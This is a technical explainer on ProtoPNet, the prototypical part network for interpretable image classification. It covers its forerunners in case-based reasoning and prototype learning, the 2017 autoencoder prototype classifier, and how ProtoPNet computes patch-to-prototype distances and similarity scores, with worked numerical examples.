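# ProtoPNet: how the prototypical part network works and how it is trained

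## Case-based reasoning, prototypes and convolutional networks

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, classifies images by comparing parts of them with parts of its training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network and tested it mainly on photographs of birds. The network holds a set of prototypes, each standing for a part of some training image, such as the head of one particular bird, and it measures how closely any patch of a new photograph matches each prototype. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for its best match to a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for its best match to the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. The network computes a weighted sum of such scores for every species and picks the species with the highest total. The user can read the same comparisons as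 an explanation of the classification, for example that the bird's head looks like the head in a training image.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. In the bird experiments the grid measures 224 × 224 × 3, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At every position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complicated patterns. Training sets the filters' weights.

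ProtoPNet's backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-16, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues put two small convolutional layers on top, and the output is the feature map, a grid of height H, width W and depth D. For the bird photographs, H and W are 7 and D is 128, 256 or 512, so the map has 49 cells, each holding a vector of D numbers. Each cell is a latent patch ("latent" because its numbers describe the picture in the network's internal terms). If the photograph is divided evenly, a latent patch lines up with a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its vector also depends on pixels well outside that square because the filters are stacked.

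A prototype is a vector with the same depth D, so the network can measure how far it lies from any latent patch. It uses the L2 distance, also known as Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance carried over to D dimensions:

$$\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|_2=\sqrt{(z_1-p_1)^2+\dots+(z_D-p_D)^2}$$

Many formulas in this field drop the square root and use the squared distance, which leaves the order of near and far unchanged.

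At the other end of the network, each class receives a score that can be any real number. This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$s(\mathbf{v})_k=\frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\exp(v_{k'})}$$

Three species with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. This is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class, averaged over the training images. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first species is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Stochastic gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using one small batch of training images at a time.

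### Explanations before and after the fact

An ordinary convolutional network outputs a bird's species but no explanation. Anyone who wants to know why it chose that species has to construct a post hoc explanation, meaning one made afterwards. Saliency maps, for instance, mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Activation maximization searches for an artificial image that makes some part of the network respond as strongly as possible.

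*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave two reasons to distrust such methods. First, it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one decision, none of which includes the real reason. Second, the images found by activation maximization tend to be grey and unreadable, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking pictures, and the result then reflects that preference as well as the network.

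ProtoPNet adds up the same similarity scores that it shows the user, so its explanation reflects the actual calculation. The explanation also points to an earlier example that each highlighted region resembles, whereas attention models only highlight the regions that count towards the answer. A person may still not understand a given score, because two patches can be close together in the feature map's D dimensions for a reason that no viewer would guess from the photographs.

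### Reasoning from old cases

Justifying a decision by pointing to an earlier one is an old idea in artificial intelligence. In *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, Kolodner (1992) described the method as using old experiences to understand and solve new problems, and opened with the example of a host planning a dinner. The host wants to grill fish but remembers that one guest, Anne, once refused it. The host then remembers that Anne ate mahi-mahi at a restaurant. The fish she refused was whole, with its head on, while the mahi-mahi was a fillet, more like steak, so the host thinks swordfish might do.

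Kolodner distinguishes two styles of case-based reasoning. In the problem-solving style, the reasoner adapts an old solution, as a cook might replace the cheese in a tart with tofu. In the interpretive style, the reasoner uses old cases to judge or classify a new one, as lawyers do with precedents. ProtoPNet belongs to the interpretive style.

ProtoPNet had a forerunner in case-based reasoning called PROTOS, a program of the late 1980s that diagnosed hearing disorders. PROTOS looked for the stored case that best matched a new patient and gave the patient that case's diagnosis, rather than applying a definition of each disorder. It also recorded how typical each case was and which features distinguished similar cases. For example, one patient at first seemed to have "cochlear-age". The most typical case of that disorder matched poorly, but a stored link labelled "notch-at-4k" led from it to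 a case of "cochlear-age-and-noise". The new patient had that notch too, and PROTOS chose the second diagnosis.

Case-based reasoning depends on finding the right old case, which Kolodner calls the indexing problem. Surface features often mislead. For example, the ratio between the attacker's and defender's strengths is more useful for predicting who will win a battle than either strength alone, so a program should compare battles by this ratio, which it first has to derive. The problem is worse with pixels, because two photographs of one species can differ at nearly every pixel. In ProtoPNet, the backbone derives the features to compare. The network implements only part of case-based reasoning as Kolodner describes it. It retrieves and compares cases, but it does not adapt old solutions or store new cases after training.

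### Choosing which cases to keep

The simplest case-based classifier is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores every training example and gives a new item the label of the closest one. It often works well, but nobody can look through thousands of stored examples to see what its predictions are based on. A prototype classifier keeps only a selection of examples, so there are fewer to inspect.

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, worked out what a good selection would be. Draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate. The prototypes of a class should then cover as many training points of that class as possible and as few points of other classes, and there should not be many prototypes. Put as an optimization problem, the method minimises

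$$\sum_i \xi_i+\sum_i \eta_i+\lambda\,(\text{number of prototypes})$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers training point i, $\eta_i$ counts the prototypes of other classes that do cover it, and λ is a small price per prototype. An exact solution is out of reach for large datasets, so their preferred algorithm is greedy, adding at each step the prototype that improves the total most. A new item gets the class of its nearest prototype. If every training example is a prototype, this is just the nearest-neighbour rule again.

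They tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes. The best version misclassified 2.49% of the test images, against 3.09% for nearest neighbours. It kept only 7 of the 1,005 examples of the digit 1, which people write in much the same way, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros. The error rate is slightly optimistic, as they note, because they picked the best point on the test curve. The set of prototypes that classifies best may also be too large to interpret easily. This one had 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training set, and 2,914 of them covered no new point except themselves.

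Bien and Tibshirani also compared their prototypes with the averages produced by k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The averaged digits were blurred, while the selected ones were sharp and more varied because each was a single person's handwriting. With other kinds of data, an average may have no meaning. Still, prototypes that can sit anywhere in the feature space sometimes classify better than ones tied to real examples. ProtoPNet therefore lets its prototypes move freely for a while and then replaces each with the nearest real training patch, a step known as projection.

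*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) introduced a model in which cases can resemble each other in some respects and not others. Rudin also co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper. The model sorts unlabelled data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is an actual observation, and a list of the features that matter for that cluster. It treats the data as if a random process had generated them from the prototypes. For a feature that matters, the prototype's own value has a weight of λ(1 + c) and any other value has a weight of λ; for the remaining features, all values have a weight of λ. With c set to 50, as in the paper's experiments, members of a cluster mostly share the prototype's values on the important features and vary freely on the rest. In a collection of recipes, the model found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important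 ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could use such output. Twenty-four participants saw recipes as bare lists of ingredients and had to place each in one of four to six clusters. They got 85.9% right when the ingredients of a prototype recipe represented each cluster, and 71.3% when the cluster's top ingredients from a standard topic model did. They took about as long either way and stated no preference. The experimenters did not show the lists of important features, so the gain came from seeing one whole, real example. This is decent evidence for the case-based approach with recipes, but recipe ingredients have names and patches of a feature map do not.

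### Cutting images into parts

Neither of these methods compares part of one image with part of another. Computer vision had a well-established way to do this, the bag-of-visual-words model, which borrows from text search. *Video Google* (Sivic and Zisserman, 2003) used it to search a feature film for every appearance of an object. The program picked out distinctive regions in the frames and described each with SIFT, a fixed method that summarises the directions of brightness changes around a point in 128 numbers. K-means then grouped these descriptions into clusters, the visual "words", and the program could look up frames by the words they contained.

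In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues used this approach to classify images into seven categories, including faces, cars and bicycles. They extracted about 640,000 SIFT descriptions from 1,776 images and chose a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each a cluster of similar descriptions. They then counted how many of each image's patches fell into each cluster and trained a separate classifier to predict the category from those counts.

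A visual word is already a kind of prototype for an image part, but it explains little. Csurka and colleagues point out that their words need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". The stages of their system are also not trained together. SIFT is the same for every task, k-means groups the descriptions by distance alone, and the classifier is trained on the resulting counts. Csurka and colleagues ran k-means many times and kept the vocabulary that classified best, but this only chooses among finished vocabularies. A misclassified image never changes how the system describes a patch or where the cluster centres lie, whereas in ProtoPNet it can change both the patch descriptions and the prototypes, because gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together.

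### Another meaning of "prototype"

Learning features and prototypes together was not new in itself. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, did it for few-shot classification, where a system must recognise classes that were absent from its training data after seeing only a few examples of each. The similar name causes some confusion, because their prototypes are class averages. A network $f$ maps each example to a vector, and the prototype of class k is the mean over the set $S_k$ of that class's examples:

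$$\mathbf{c}_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}_i\in S_k} f(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

A softmax over the negative distances to these means gives the class probabilities. The mean is a sensible choice because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the examples. Snell and colleagues reached 68.20% accuracy on a benchmark of small photographs, with five new classes and five examples of each. The better of two versions of matching networks, an earlier method that weighs the examples individually, reached 55.31%, though the two methods also differed in their distance measure and training.

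When a network's prototype is the mean of five vectors, it corresponds to no photograph that could be shown to a user. Each class in such a network also has a single prototype, which summarises whole images. In the bird experiments, each ProtoPNet class has ten prototypes, each standing for a part. After projection, each prototype is identical to a latent patch from one identifiable training photograph. Li and colleagues drew much the same contrast in 2017, when they built a classifier whose prototypes were whole images in a learned feature space. The prototypes were held close to real training examples, and an autoencoder turned them back into pictures.

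## The 2017 autoencoder classifier that came before ProtoPNet

The classifier that Li and colleagues built in 2017 compares a whole image with a small set of whole-image prototypes. It uses fifteen for handwritten digits, few enough for a user to look at them all. ProtoPNet kept much of this design, including prototypes trained by gradient descent and loss terms that tie them to real data. It dropped the decoder, which turns the prototypes into viewable images.

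### From an image to a list of distances

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to reproduce an image. The encoder $f$ compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from the code. The rebuilt image can only be good if the code keeps the main features of the original.

Li and colleagues first applied their model to MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their encoder has four convolutional layers. The filters move two cells at a time, so the grid shrinks to 14 × 14, 7 × 7, 4 × 4 and finally 2 × 2. The last layer has ten filters, so the code is 2 × 2 × 10, or 40 numbers in place of 784 pixels. A sigmoid function keeps each number between 0 and 1, so the prototypes can start at random points in a bounded space, which limits the space that training has to search.

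The network then lays the 40 numbers out as a single vector $\mathbf{z}$. The prototype layer holds $m$ vectors of the same length and outputs the squared distance from $\mathbf{z}$ to each of them:

$$d_j=\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,m$$

A linear layer multiplies the vector of these distances, $\mathbf{d}$, by a matrix $W$, which has one weight for every pair of class and prototype. Softmax then turns the resulting logits, $\mathbf{v}=W\mathbf{d}$, into probabilities.

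The simplest version has one prototype per class and uses the negative identity matrix for $W$. Each class's logit is the negative squared distance to its prototype, so the model predicts the class of the nearest prototype. Snell and colleagues use the same rule, with class averages as the prototypes. But nobody knows in advance how many prototypes a class needs, and people write some digits in more ways than others. Li and colleagues therefore choose only the total number of prototypes and learn $W$ during training. Their prototypes have no assigned class when training begins, whereas ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a class from the start.

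A prototype has the same format as an encoded image, so the decoder can turn it into a picture at any point during training. The picture is new, though, and may not match any training digit.

### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises

$$L=E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2$$

where $E$ is the cross-entropy and $R$ is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, averaged over the training images. The three λs set the relative importance of the terms, and for MNIST all three are 0.05.

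With $E$ and $R$ alone, a prototype could settle in a part of the code space where no training image lands. It might still help with classification there, but the decoder would never have learned to draw anything from that region. The remaining two terms address this:

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|\mathbf{p}_j-f(\mathbf{x}_i)\|_2^2$$

$$R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|f(\mathbf{x}_i)-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2$$

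$R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, so it is small when every prototype lies near some encoded training image. $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, so it is small when every encoded training image lies near some prototype.

Either of $R_1$ and $R_2$ can be small while the other is large. Suppose that codes are single numbers and that four training images have the codes 0, 1, 9 and 10. Two prototypes at 0 and 1 make $R_1$ zero, since each coincides with an image's code, but $R_2$ is 36.25 because the images at 9 and 10 have no prototype nearby. Moving the prototypes to 0.5 and 9.5 brings both terms to 0.25. Adding a third prototype at 100 then raises $R_1$ to about 2,700 but leaves $R_2$ at 0.25, because every image already has a closer prototype.

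Computing $R_1$ exactly would be slow because its minimum runs over the whole training set. The encoder changes with every step of gradient descent, so each step would require encoding all 55,000 training digits again. Li and colleagues instead take the minimum over the current minibatch of 250 random images. The other three terms are averages over training images, so a random batch gives a fair estimate of them. One of these terms, $R_2$, also contains a minimum, but it is over the fifteen prototypes, which are always available.

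The shortcut can overestimate $R_1$ but never underestimate it, because the nearest of 250 images is never closer than the nearest of all 55,000. Each batch also pulls a prototype towards a different image, which probably leaves the prototype among several similar images rather than exactly at one.

Li and colleagues minimise all four terms together, rather than training the autoencoder first and adding the classifier later, so the encoder has to produce codes that suit both reconstruction and classification.

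### Why the important weights are negative

The linear layer receives distances, so a large input means a poor match. A prototype therefore needs a negative weight to its own class, so that the class's score falls as the image gets farther from the prototype. Li and colleagues call the digit that a decoded prototype resembles its "visual class", and their table of learned weights shows this pattern. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 to class 0, while its other nine weights lie between −1.77 and 6.16. The prototypes that look like a 1 and a 4 have weights of −24.16 and −21.75 to their own digits. Three prototypes look like a 6, and the negative weight to class 6 is divided among them (−11.12, −10.56 and −11.20).

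Li and colleagues also give the distances for one test image of a 6. It lies 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the three prototypes that look like a 6. The next closest is the 0, at 0.70, and the farthest is a 3, at 1.69. Multiplying all fifteen distances by the weights gives class 6 a logit of about 24.3. Class 0 comes second with about 10.2, and the contributions to the two logits break down as follows (the columns may be off by 0.1 because of rounding):

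| Prototypes | Contribution to class 6 | Contribution to class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The three that look like a 6 | −9.2 | −1.4 |
| The one that looks like a 0 | +1.3 | −18.0 |
| The other eleven | +32.3 | +29.5 |
| Logit | 24.3 | 10.2 |

Softmax turns this lead into near certainty, and Li and colleagues report a probability of 99.99% for class 6. Class 6 wins because the image is too far from the 0 prototype, which lowers class 0's score by 18 points. The close matches with the three 6s do not produce the lead directly, since they lower class 6's score more than class 0's. Even a small distance lowers the score when it is multiplied by a weight near −11. The other digits score even lower. For example, class 4 loses 27.8 points because the image lies 1.28 from the prototype that looks like a 4.

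The classifier therefore works by elimination. A perfect match adds nothing to a class's score and only avoids a penalty. This makes an explanation awkward to read, because the user wants to know what the image resembles and the score mostly reflects what it doesn't. ProtoPNet converts distances into similarity scores that are high for close matches, so a match can raise the score of its class.

One of the fifteen prototypes does not fit the pattern. It looks like a 2, but its weight to class 2 is only −2.69, against −4.82 to class 7 and −4.14 to class 8. An image far from this prototype loses points for all three digits, so the three classes in effect share it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the 2 would look like a 7 with its tail hidden, and like an 8 with a line added from its upper-left end to its lower-right end. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on how the prototype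 looks. The weights show that the classes share the prototype, but they apply to a single distance between the image and the prototype, which cannot show which strokes matter.

### Results on digits and clothes

On MNIST, the model classified 99.22% of the 10,000 test images correctly after 1,500 passes through the training set. Li and colleagues then trained two similar networks without the interpretable parts. The first kept the decoder but had an ordinary layer with fifteen outputs instead of the prototype layer. It reached 99.24%, which is two more correct images than the original model. The second had no decoder either, which made it a regular convolutional network, and it reached 99.23%, one more correct image than the original.

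The prototypes therefore barely reduce accuracy on this task. MNIST is an easy test, though. A convolutional network from 1998 had already reached 99.2%, and results on a dataset where every design does well show little about how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to this case.

The decoder also reconstructed images well, with a squared error that averaged 4.22 per image, summed over 784 pixels. That is a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The decoded prototypes were sharp and mostly looked like real handwriting. When a digit had several prototypes, they showed different ways of writing it, such as 6s whose loops end at the bottom or at the side, and 3s with different curves.

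Li and colleagues ran the same model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in ten classes, each the same size as an MNIST image. It reached 89.95% accuracy, in the middle of the 87.6% to 92.5% range listed on the dataset's website for convolutional networks of similar complexity. This comparison is looser than the one on MNIST because other people trained those networks in their own ways.

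Every type of clothing got at least one prototype, but the pictures lacked details such as stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to rely on an item's outline. But a code of 40 numbers may be too small to store such details. In that case the decoder would leave them out whether or not they helped with classification, and their absence would be little evidence of how the network tells a shirt from a coat.

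### Cars, and what happens without $R_1$ and $R_2$

The third dataset consists of computer-rendered colour images of cars, 64 × 64 pixels each. Each car appears from eleven angles, 15 degrees apart, and the network classifies the images by angle. The training set has 169 cars (1,859 images) and the test set has 14 (154 images). With eleven prototypes, the model classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, against 94.2% for a network without the decoder and prototype layer, a difference of one image. The gap on the training images was wider, at 98.2% against 99.8%. Li and colleagues observed that $R_1$ and $R_2$ seemed to reduce overfitting (memorising the training data), but left measuring the size of this effect to future work.

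All eleven decoded cars had the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues conclude that the network learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle, as it is in this task. The average colour also suggests that each prototype lies between real cars. $R_1$ allows this because it penalises each prototype's distance to the nearest training image but doesn't force that distance to zero.

They used the cars to test the two terms by removing them:

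- Without either term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images.
- Without $R_1$ alone, they again did not look real.
- Without $R_2$ alone, some of the prototypes resembled one another, and the set as a whole did not cover the range of training images.

The formulas predict these failures. $R_2$ does not move a prototype that is not the nearest one for any image, so without $R_1$ such a prototype can drift to a point that decodes to a meaningless image. $R_1$ alone allows several prototypes to gather around the same few images. Li and colleagues' evidence is a handful of pictures from one dataset, which they judged by eye. ProtoPNet's cluster cost is adapted from $R_2$, with patches in place of whole images.

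### Pictures that a decoder cannot draw

Digits, clothes and rendered cars vary much less than photographs do. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder of the 2017 model fails to produce realistic prototypes on natural images such as those in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier can still use such a prototype because it needs only the vector, but the decoded image is too blurry to explain much to the user.

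The reconstruction loss is probably part of the cause, because predicting an average lowers it. Suppose that the code does not record whether a pixel in a patch of fur is black (0) or white (1), and that both are equally common. Predicting either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25. A decoder that minimises squared error will therefore output grey. Photographs lose more detail this way than images of digits because they have more of it.

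The same problem appeared in *AutoProtoNet* (2022), which produced pictures of the kind of class prototype that Snell and colleagues had introduced. On a benchmark of small photographs, the pictures were generally too blurry for people to judge whether the network had learned a class properly. The paper partly attributes this to the low resolution of the photographs.

Other researchers have tried to improve the decoder rather than remove it. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *ProtoVAE* that a learned prototype may lie far from the training data, where an ordinary autoencoder reconstructs badly. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes for each image instead of a single code. The decoder learns from random samples of these distributions, and the loss pulls each distribution towards the prototypes of the image's class,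 so the decoder learns to reconstruct from codes near the prototypes. Their model scored 84.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.9% for a network with the same encoder and no prototypes.

An accurate model can still have prototypes that decode into unreadable pictures. In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) trained ProtoVAE to separate odd from even digits on an unbalanced version of MNIST, and most of its decoded prototypes were abstract shapes. Their own model treats the training codes as a mixture of Gaussian clouds and uses the centre of each cloud as a prototype. Its prototypes showed every digit recognisably in the same test, and the model scored 82.0% on CIFAR-10. They still prefer a decoder to ProtoPNet's use of the nearest training example, which they think can misrepresent a prototype.

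ProtoPNet has no decoder. Its projection step eliminates the distance between a prototype and the training data, which $R_1$ only reduces, so the user can look at the training photograph itself. Chen and colleagues say the network is also easier to train without a decoder.

### One distance for the whole image

The 2017 model's other problem is that it can only compare entire images, which a better decoder would not have fixed. A prototype must have the same shape as the code of a full image, and the distance between them is a single sum over all the numbers in the code. If a bird's head matches a prototype closely but its tail does not, the sum combines the two, and the user cannot tell how well each part matched.

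The position of an object also matters. In the 2 × 2 × 10 code for digits, the network compares the upper-left cell of the image only with the upper-left cell of the prototype. This does little harm on MNIST, where every digit is centred. In wildlife photographs, a bird's head can be anywhere in the frame, so two similar heads in opposite corners would be compared with different cells of the prototype.

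Chen and colleagues use a Florida jay to illustrate their goal. Someone identifying the bird might say that its head looks like a typical Florida jay's, even though its tail could belong to either a Florida jay or a blue jay. This requires comparing the head and tail separately. ProtoPNet can do this because its prototypes are smaller than the feature map and can match at any position in the image.

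## How ProtoPNet scores the similarity between image patches and prototypes

For each bird photograph, ProtoPNet compares 49 latent patches with 2,000 prototypes and reduces the results to one similarity score per prototype. The last layer receives only these scores.

### From the photograph to 49 latent patches

The backbone reduces the 224 × 224 photograph to 7 × 7 cells. The number of values per cell depends on the backbone: VGG-16 outputs 512 and DenseNet-121 outputs 1,024. Chen and colleagues add two layers that change this number to D. They chose D by cross-validation, training with each option on part of the data and comparing accuracy on the rest. The filters in the added layers are 1 × 1, so each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in one cell at a time, plus a constant, using the same weights for all 49 cells.

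The first of the two layers ends in a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second ends in a sigmoid:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid in the last convolutional layer keeps every number in a latent patch between 0 and 1, as in the 2017 autoencoder model. Two latent patches can differ by at most 1 in each of their D numbers, so their squared distance is at most D. Without this limit, the backbone could increase the distances between species by outputting larger numbers. Prototypes can leave the 0 to 1 range during training, but projection brings them back because it replaces each one with a real latent patch.

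Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that the original code mistakenly initializes this layer's weights, which come before the sigmoid, with a rule meant for ReLU. If the layer has as many inputs as outputs, the weights are about 1.4 times as large as they would be under the rule that Carmichael and colleagues use instead. They list the change among several minor improvements.

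### Computing 98,000 distances with convolutions

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total, and each has the shape 1 × 1 × D. A prototype of this shape fits into the 7 × 7 map at 49 positions, so the network computes 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 distances per photograph. The design also allows larger prototypes, such as 2 × 2 × D, which would fit at 36 positions.

The direct way to get them is to subtract every prototype from every latent patch, square the differences and add them up. For a batch of 80 photographs and a depth of 128, this produces about a billion differences, which take up four gigabytes at the usual precision. The network avoids storing them by using an identity:

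$$\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|_2^2=\|\mathbf{z}\|_2^2-2\,\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{p}+\|\mathbf{p}\|_2^2$$

This comes from applying the rule $(a-b)^2=a^2-2ab+b^2$ to each of the D numbers and adding the results. The first term is the sum of the squared numbers in the patch, and the last is the same sum for the prototype. The dot product $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{p}$ multiplies each number in the patch by the matching number in the prototype and adds the products, which is what a convolutional filter does.

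For a patch (0.8, 0.3) and a prototype (0.9, 0.1), the patch's squared length is 0.73, the dot product times −2 is −1.50, and the prototype's squared length is 0.82. These add up to a squared distance of 0.05. Subtracting the prototype from the patch first gives differences of −0.1 and 0.2, whose squares also add up to 0.05.

A question on the PyTorch programming forum, *Similarity or distance?*, quotes the part of the released code that does this:

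1. The code squares every number in the feature map and runs a convolution whose filters consist of ones. This adds up the squares in each cell.
2. It squares and adds up the numbers in each prototype, which gives 2,000 totals.
3. It runs a second convolution over the feature map, with the prototypes themselves as filters. This gives the dot product of every patch with every prototype.
4. It combines the three terms and replaces any negative result with zero.

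The output for 80 photographs is a grid of 80 × 2,000 × 7 × 7, or about 7.8 million numbers.

On its own, the convolution in step 3 gives a rough measure of similarity rather than distance, but it tends to be higher for patches with large values. With a prototype of (0.3, 0.3), an identical patch has a dot product of 0.18, while a patch of (0.9, 0.9) has 0.54 despite being farther away. The two squared terms in the distance formula correct for this.

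A squared distance is never negative in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it slightly negative when a patch and a prototype are almost identical. Step 4 removes any negative value before the network takes a logarithm.

### Turning a distance into a similarity

The prototype layer converts each distance $d$ into a similarity:

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant. The formula can be rewritten as the difference $\log(d^2+1)-\log(d^2+\varepsilon)$. Subtracting $\log(d^2+\varepsilon)$ makes the similarity rise steeply as the patch approaches the prototype. However, $-\log(d^2+\varepsilon)$ alone would give distant patches negative values that keep falling with distance. Adding $\log(d^2+1)$ almost exactly cancels this fall at large distances, so the similarity stays positive and approaches zero.

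*This Looks Like Those* (2023) describes ε as a guard against numerical overflow. Without it, a perfect match would mean dividing by zero. It also caps the similarity at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Chen and colleagues report a score of 6.499 for one of their birds, so their ε must be below about 0.0015. With ε = 0.0001, the cap is 9.21 and the curve looks like this:

| Squared distance $d^2$ | Distance $d$ | Similarity |
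|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.01 |

Between 0.001 and 0.1, each tenfold increase in the squared distance lowers the similarity by about 2.2. Above 1, the similarity can fall only slightly further. A patch far from a prototype therefore adds almost nothing to the class scores, whereas in the 2017 model poor matches contributed the most.

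The value of ε matters only for near-perfect matches. Carmichael and colleagues set it to 0.000001 in their own network, which raises the maximum similarity to 13.8 but changes the similarity at a squared distance of 0.01 by only about 0.01. After projection, a prototype is sure to have a near-perfect match in the training image it came from.

Carmichael and colleagues also rewrote the formula as $\log(1/(d^2+\varepsilon)+1)$ to reduce rounding errors. They present the two versions as equal, but the results differ by less than ε. For inputs between 1 and 10, the new version cut the mean squared error by 27% at 32-bit precision, but the original version's error was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, already far too small to affect a classification.

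*This Looks Like Those* represents each prototype as a ball around a centre instead of a single point, and caps the similarity at its value on the ball's edge. All patches inside the ball then get the same maximum similarity, so the prototype stands for a range of patches, and several training patches can illustrate it.

### The distances behind the published scores

The formula also works in reverse. A similarity $s$ corresponds to a squared distance of

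$$d^2=\frac{1-\varepsilon e^{s}}{e^{s}-1}$$

Chen and colleagues published scores for a clay-colored sparrow and a red-bellied woodpecker, and with ε = 0.0001 these correspond to the following distances:

| Photograph and prototype | Score | $d^2$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, head of its own species | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 0.04 |
| Woodpecker, wing of its own species | 4.392 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
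| Clay-colored sparrow, head of its own species | 3.954 | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, head of a Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The sparrow's score for its own species is less than three times its score for the Brewer's sparrow, but the squared distance is about 16 times smaller. If D is 128, the numbers in the best-matching patch typically differ from those in the prototype by about 0.012 for the sparrow's own species and 0.049 for the Brewer's sparrow, on a scale from 0 to 1.

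Even the Brewer's sparrow prototype is a close match by this measure. If the numbers in a patch and a prototype were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their squared distance would average 128/6, or about 21, and the similarity would be below 0.05. Real feature maps are not random, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale, but it shows that most of the formula's range separates patches that are already near the prototype. This suits a network that must tell apart sparrows with similar heads.

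In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained their own ProtoPNets on the same birds and found that scores of 4 or more are very high in practice. Such a score requires a squared distance below about 0.019 under Chen and colleagues' formula. Hoffmann and colleagues print the formula with plain distances instead of squared ones, so in their version the sparrow's score of 3.954 would mean a distance of about 0.02 instead of 0.14. *This Looks Like Those* gives the squared version, as Chen and colleagues do.

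### Keeping only the best match

Each prototype now has an activation map, a 7 × 7 grid of its similarities to the 49 latent patches. The network can enlarge this map to the size of the photograph and show it as a heat map. For classification it keeps only the highest value, an operation known as max pooling:

$$g_j=\max_{i=1,\dots,49}\;\log\frac{d_{ij}^2+1}{d_{ij}^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the i-th latent patch and the j-th prototype, and $g_j$ is that prototype's similarity score. Carmichael and colleagues describe finding the smallest distance first and then converting it to a similarity. Both orders give the same score because similarity always falls as distance grows, but finding the smallest distance first requires 2,000 logarithms instead of 98,000.

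A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the feature map has only four cells with two numbers each, and that there are two prototypes, A = (0.8, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.9):

| Cell | Vector | $d^2$ to A | Similarity to A | $d^2$ to B | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | **4.61** | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Top right | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 1.88 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
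| Bottom left | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Bottom right | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.08 | **2.60** |

The network passes on 4.61 for A and 2.60 for B. Shuffling the four cells would not change these scores. A bird's head can therefore match wherever it appears in the photograph. However, the scores do not record where the parts are relative to each other, so a photograph with the head below the tail could score as well as one with the parts in their usual places.

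Max pooling also discards how often a part appears. If the top-right cell were a copy of the top-left one, A's score would still be 4.61. Suppose a prototype stands for a single pale wing bar, and two bird species differ in whether they have one bar or two. The prototype's score can't separate them if the bars fall in different patches. The backbone may partly make up for both losses, because a latent patch also depends on pixels outside its own square, so its vector can carry some information about the surroundings.

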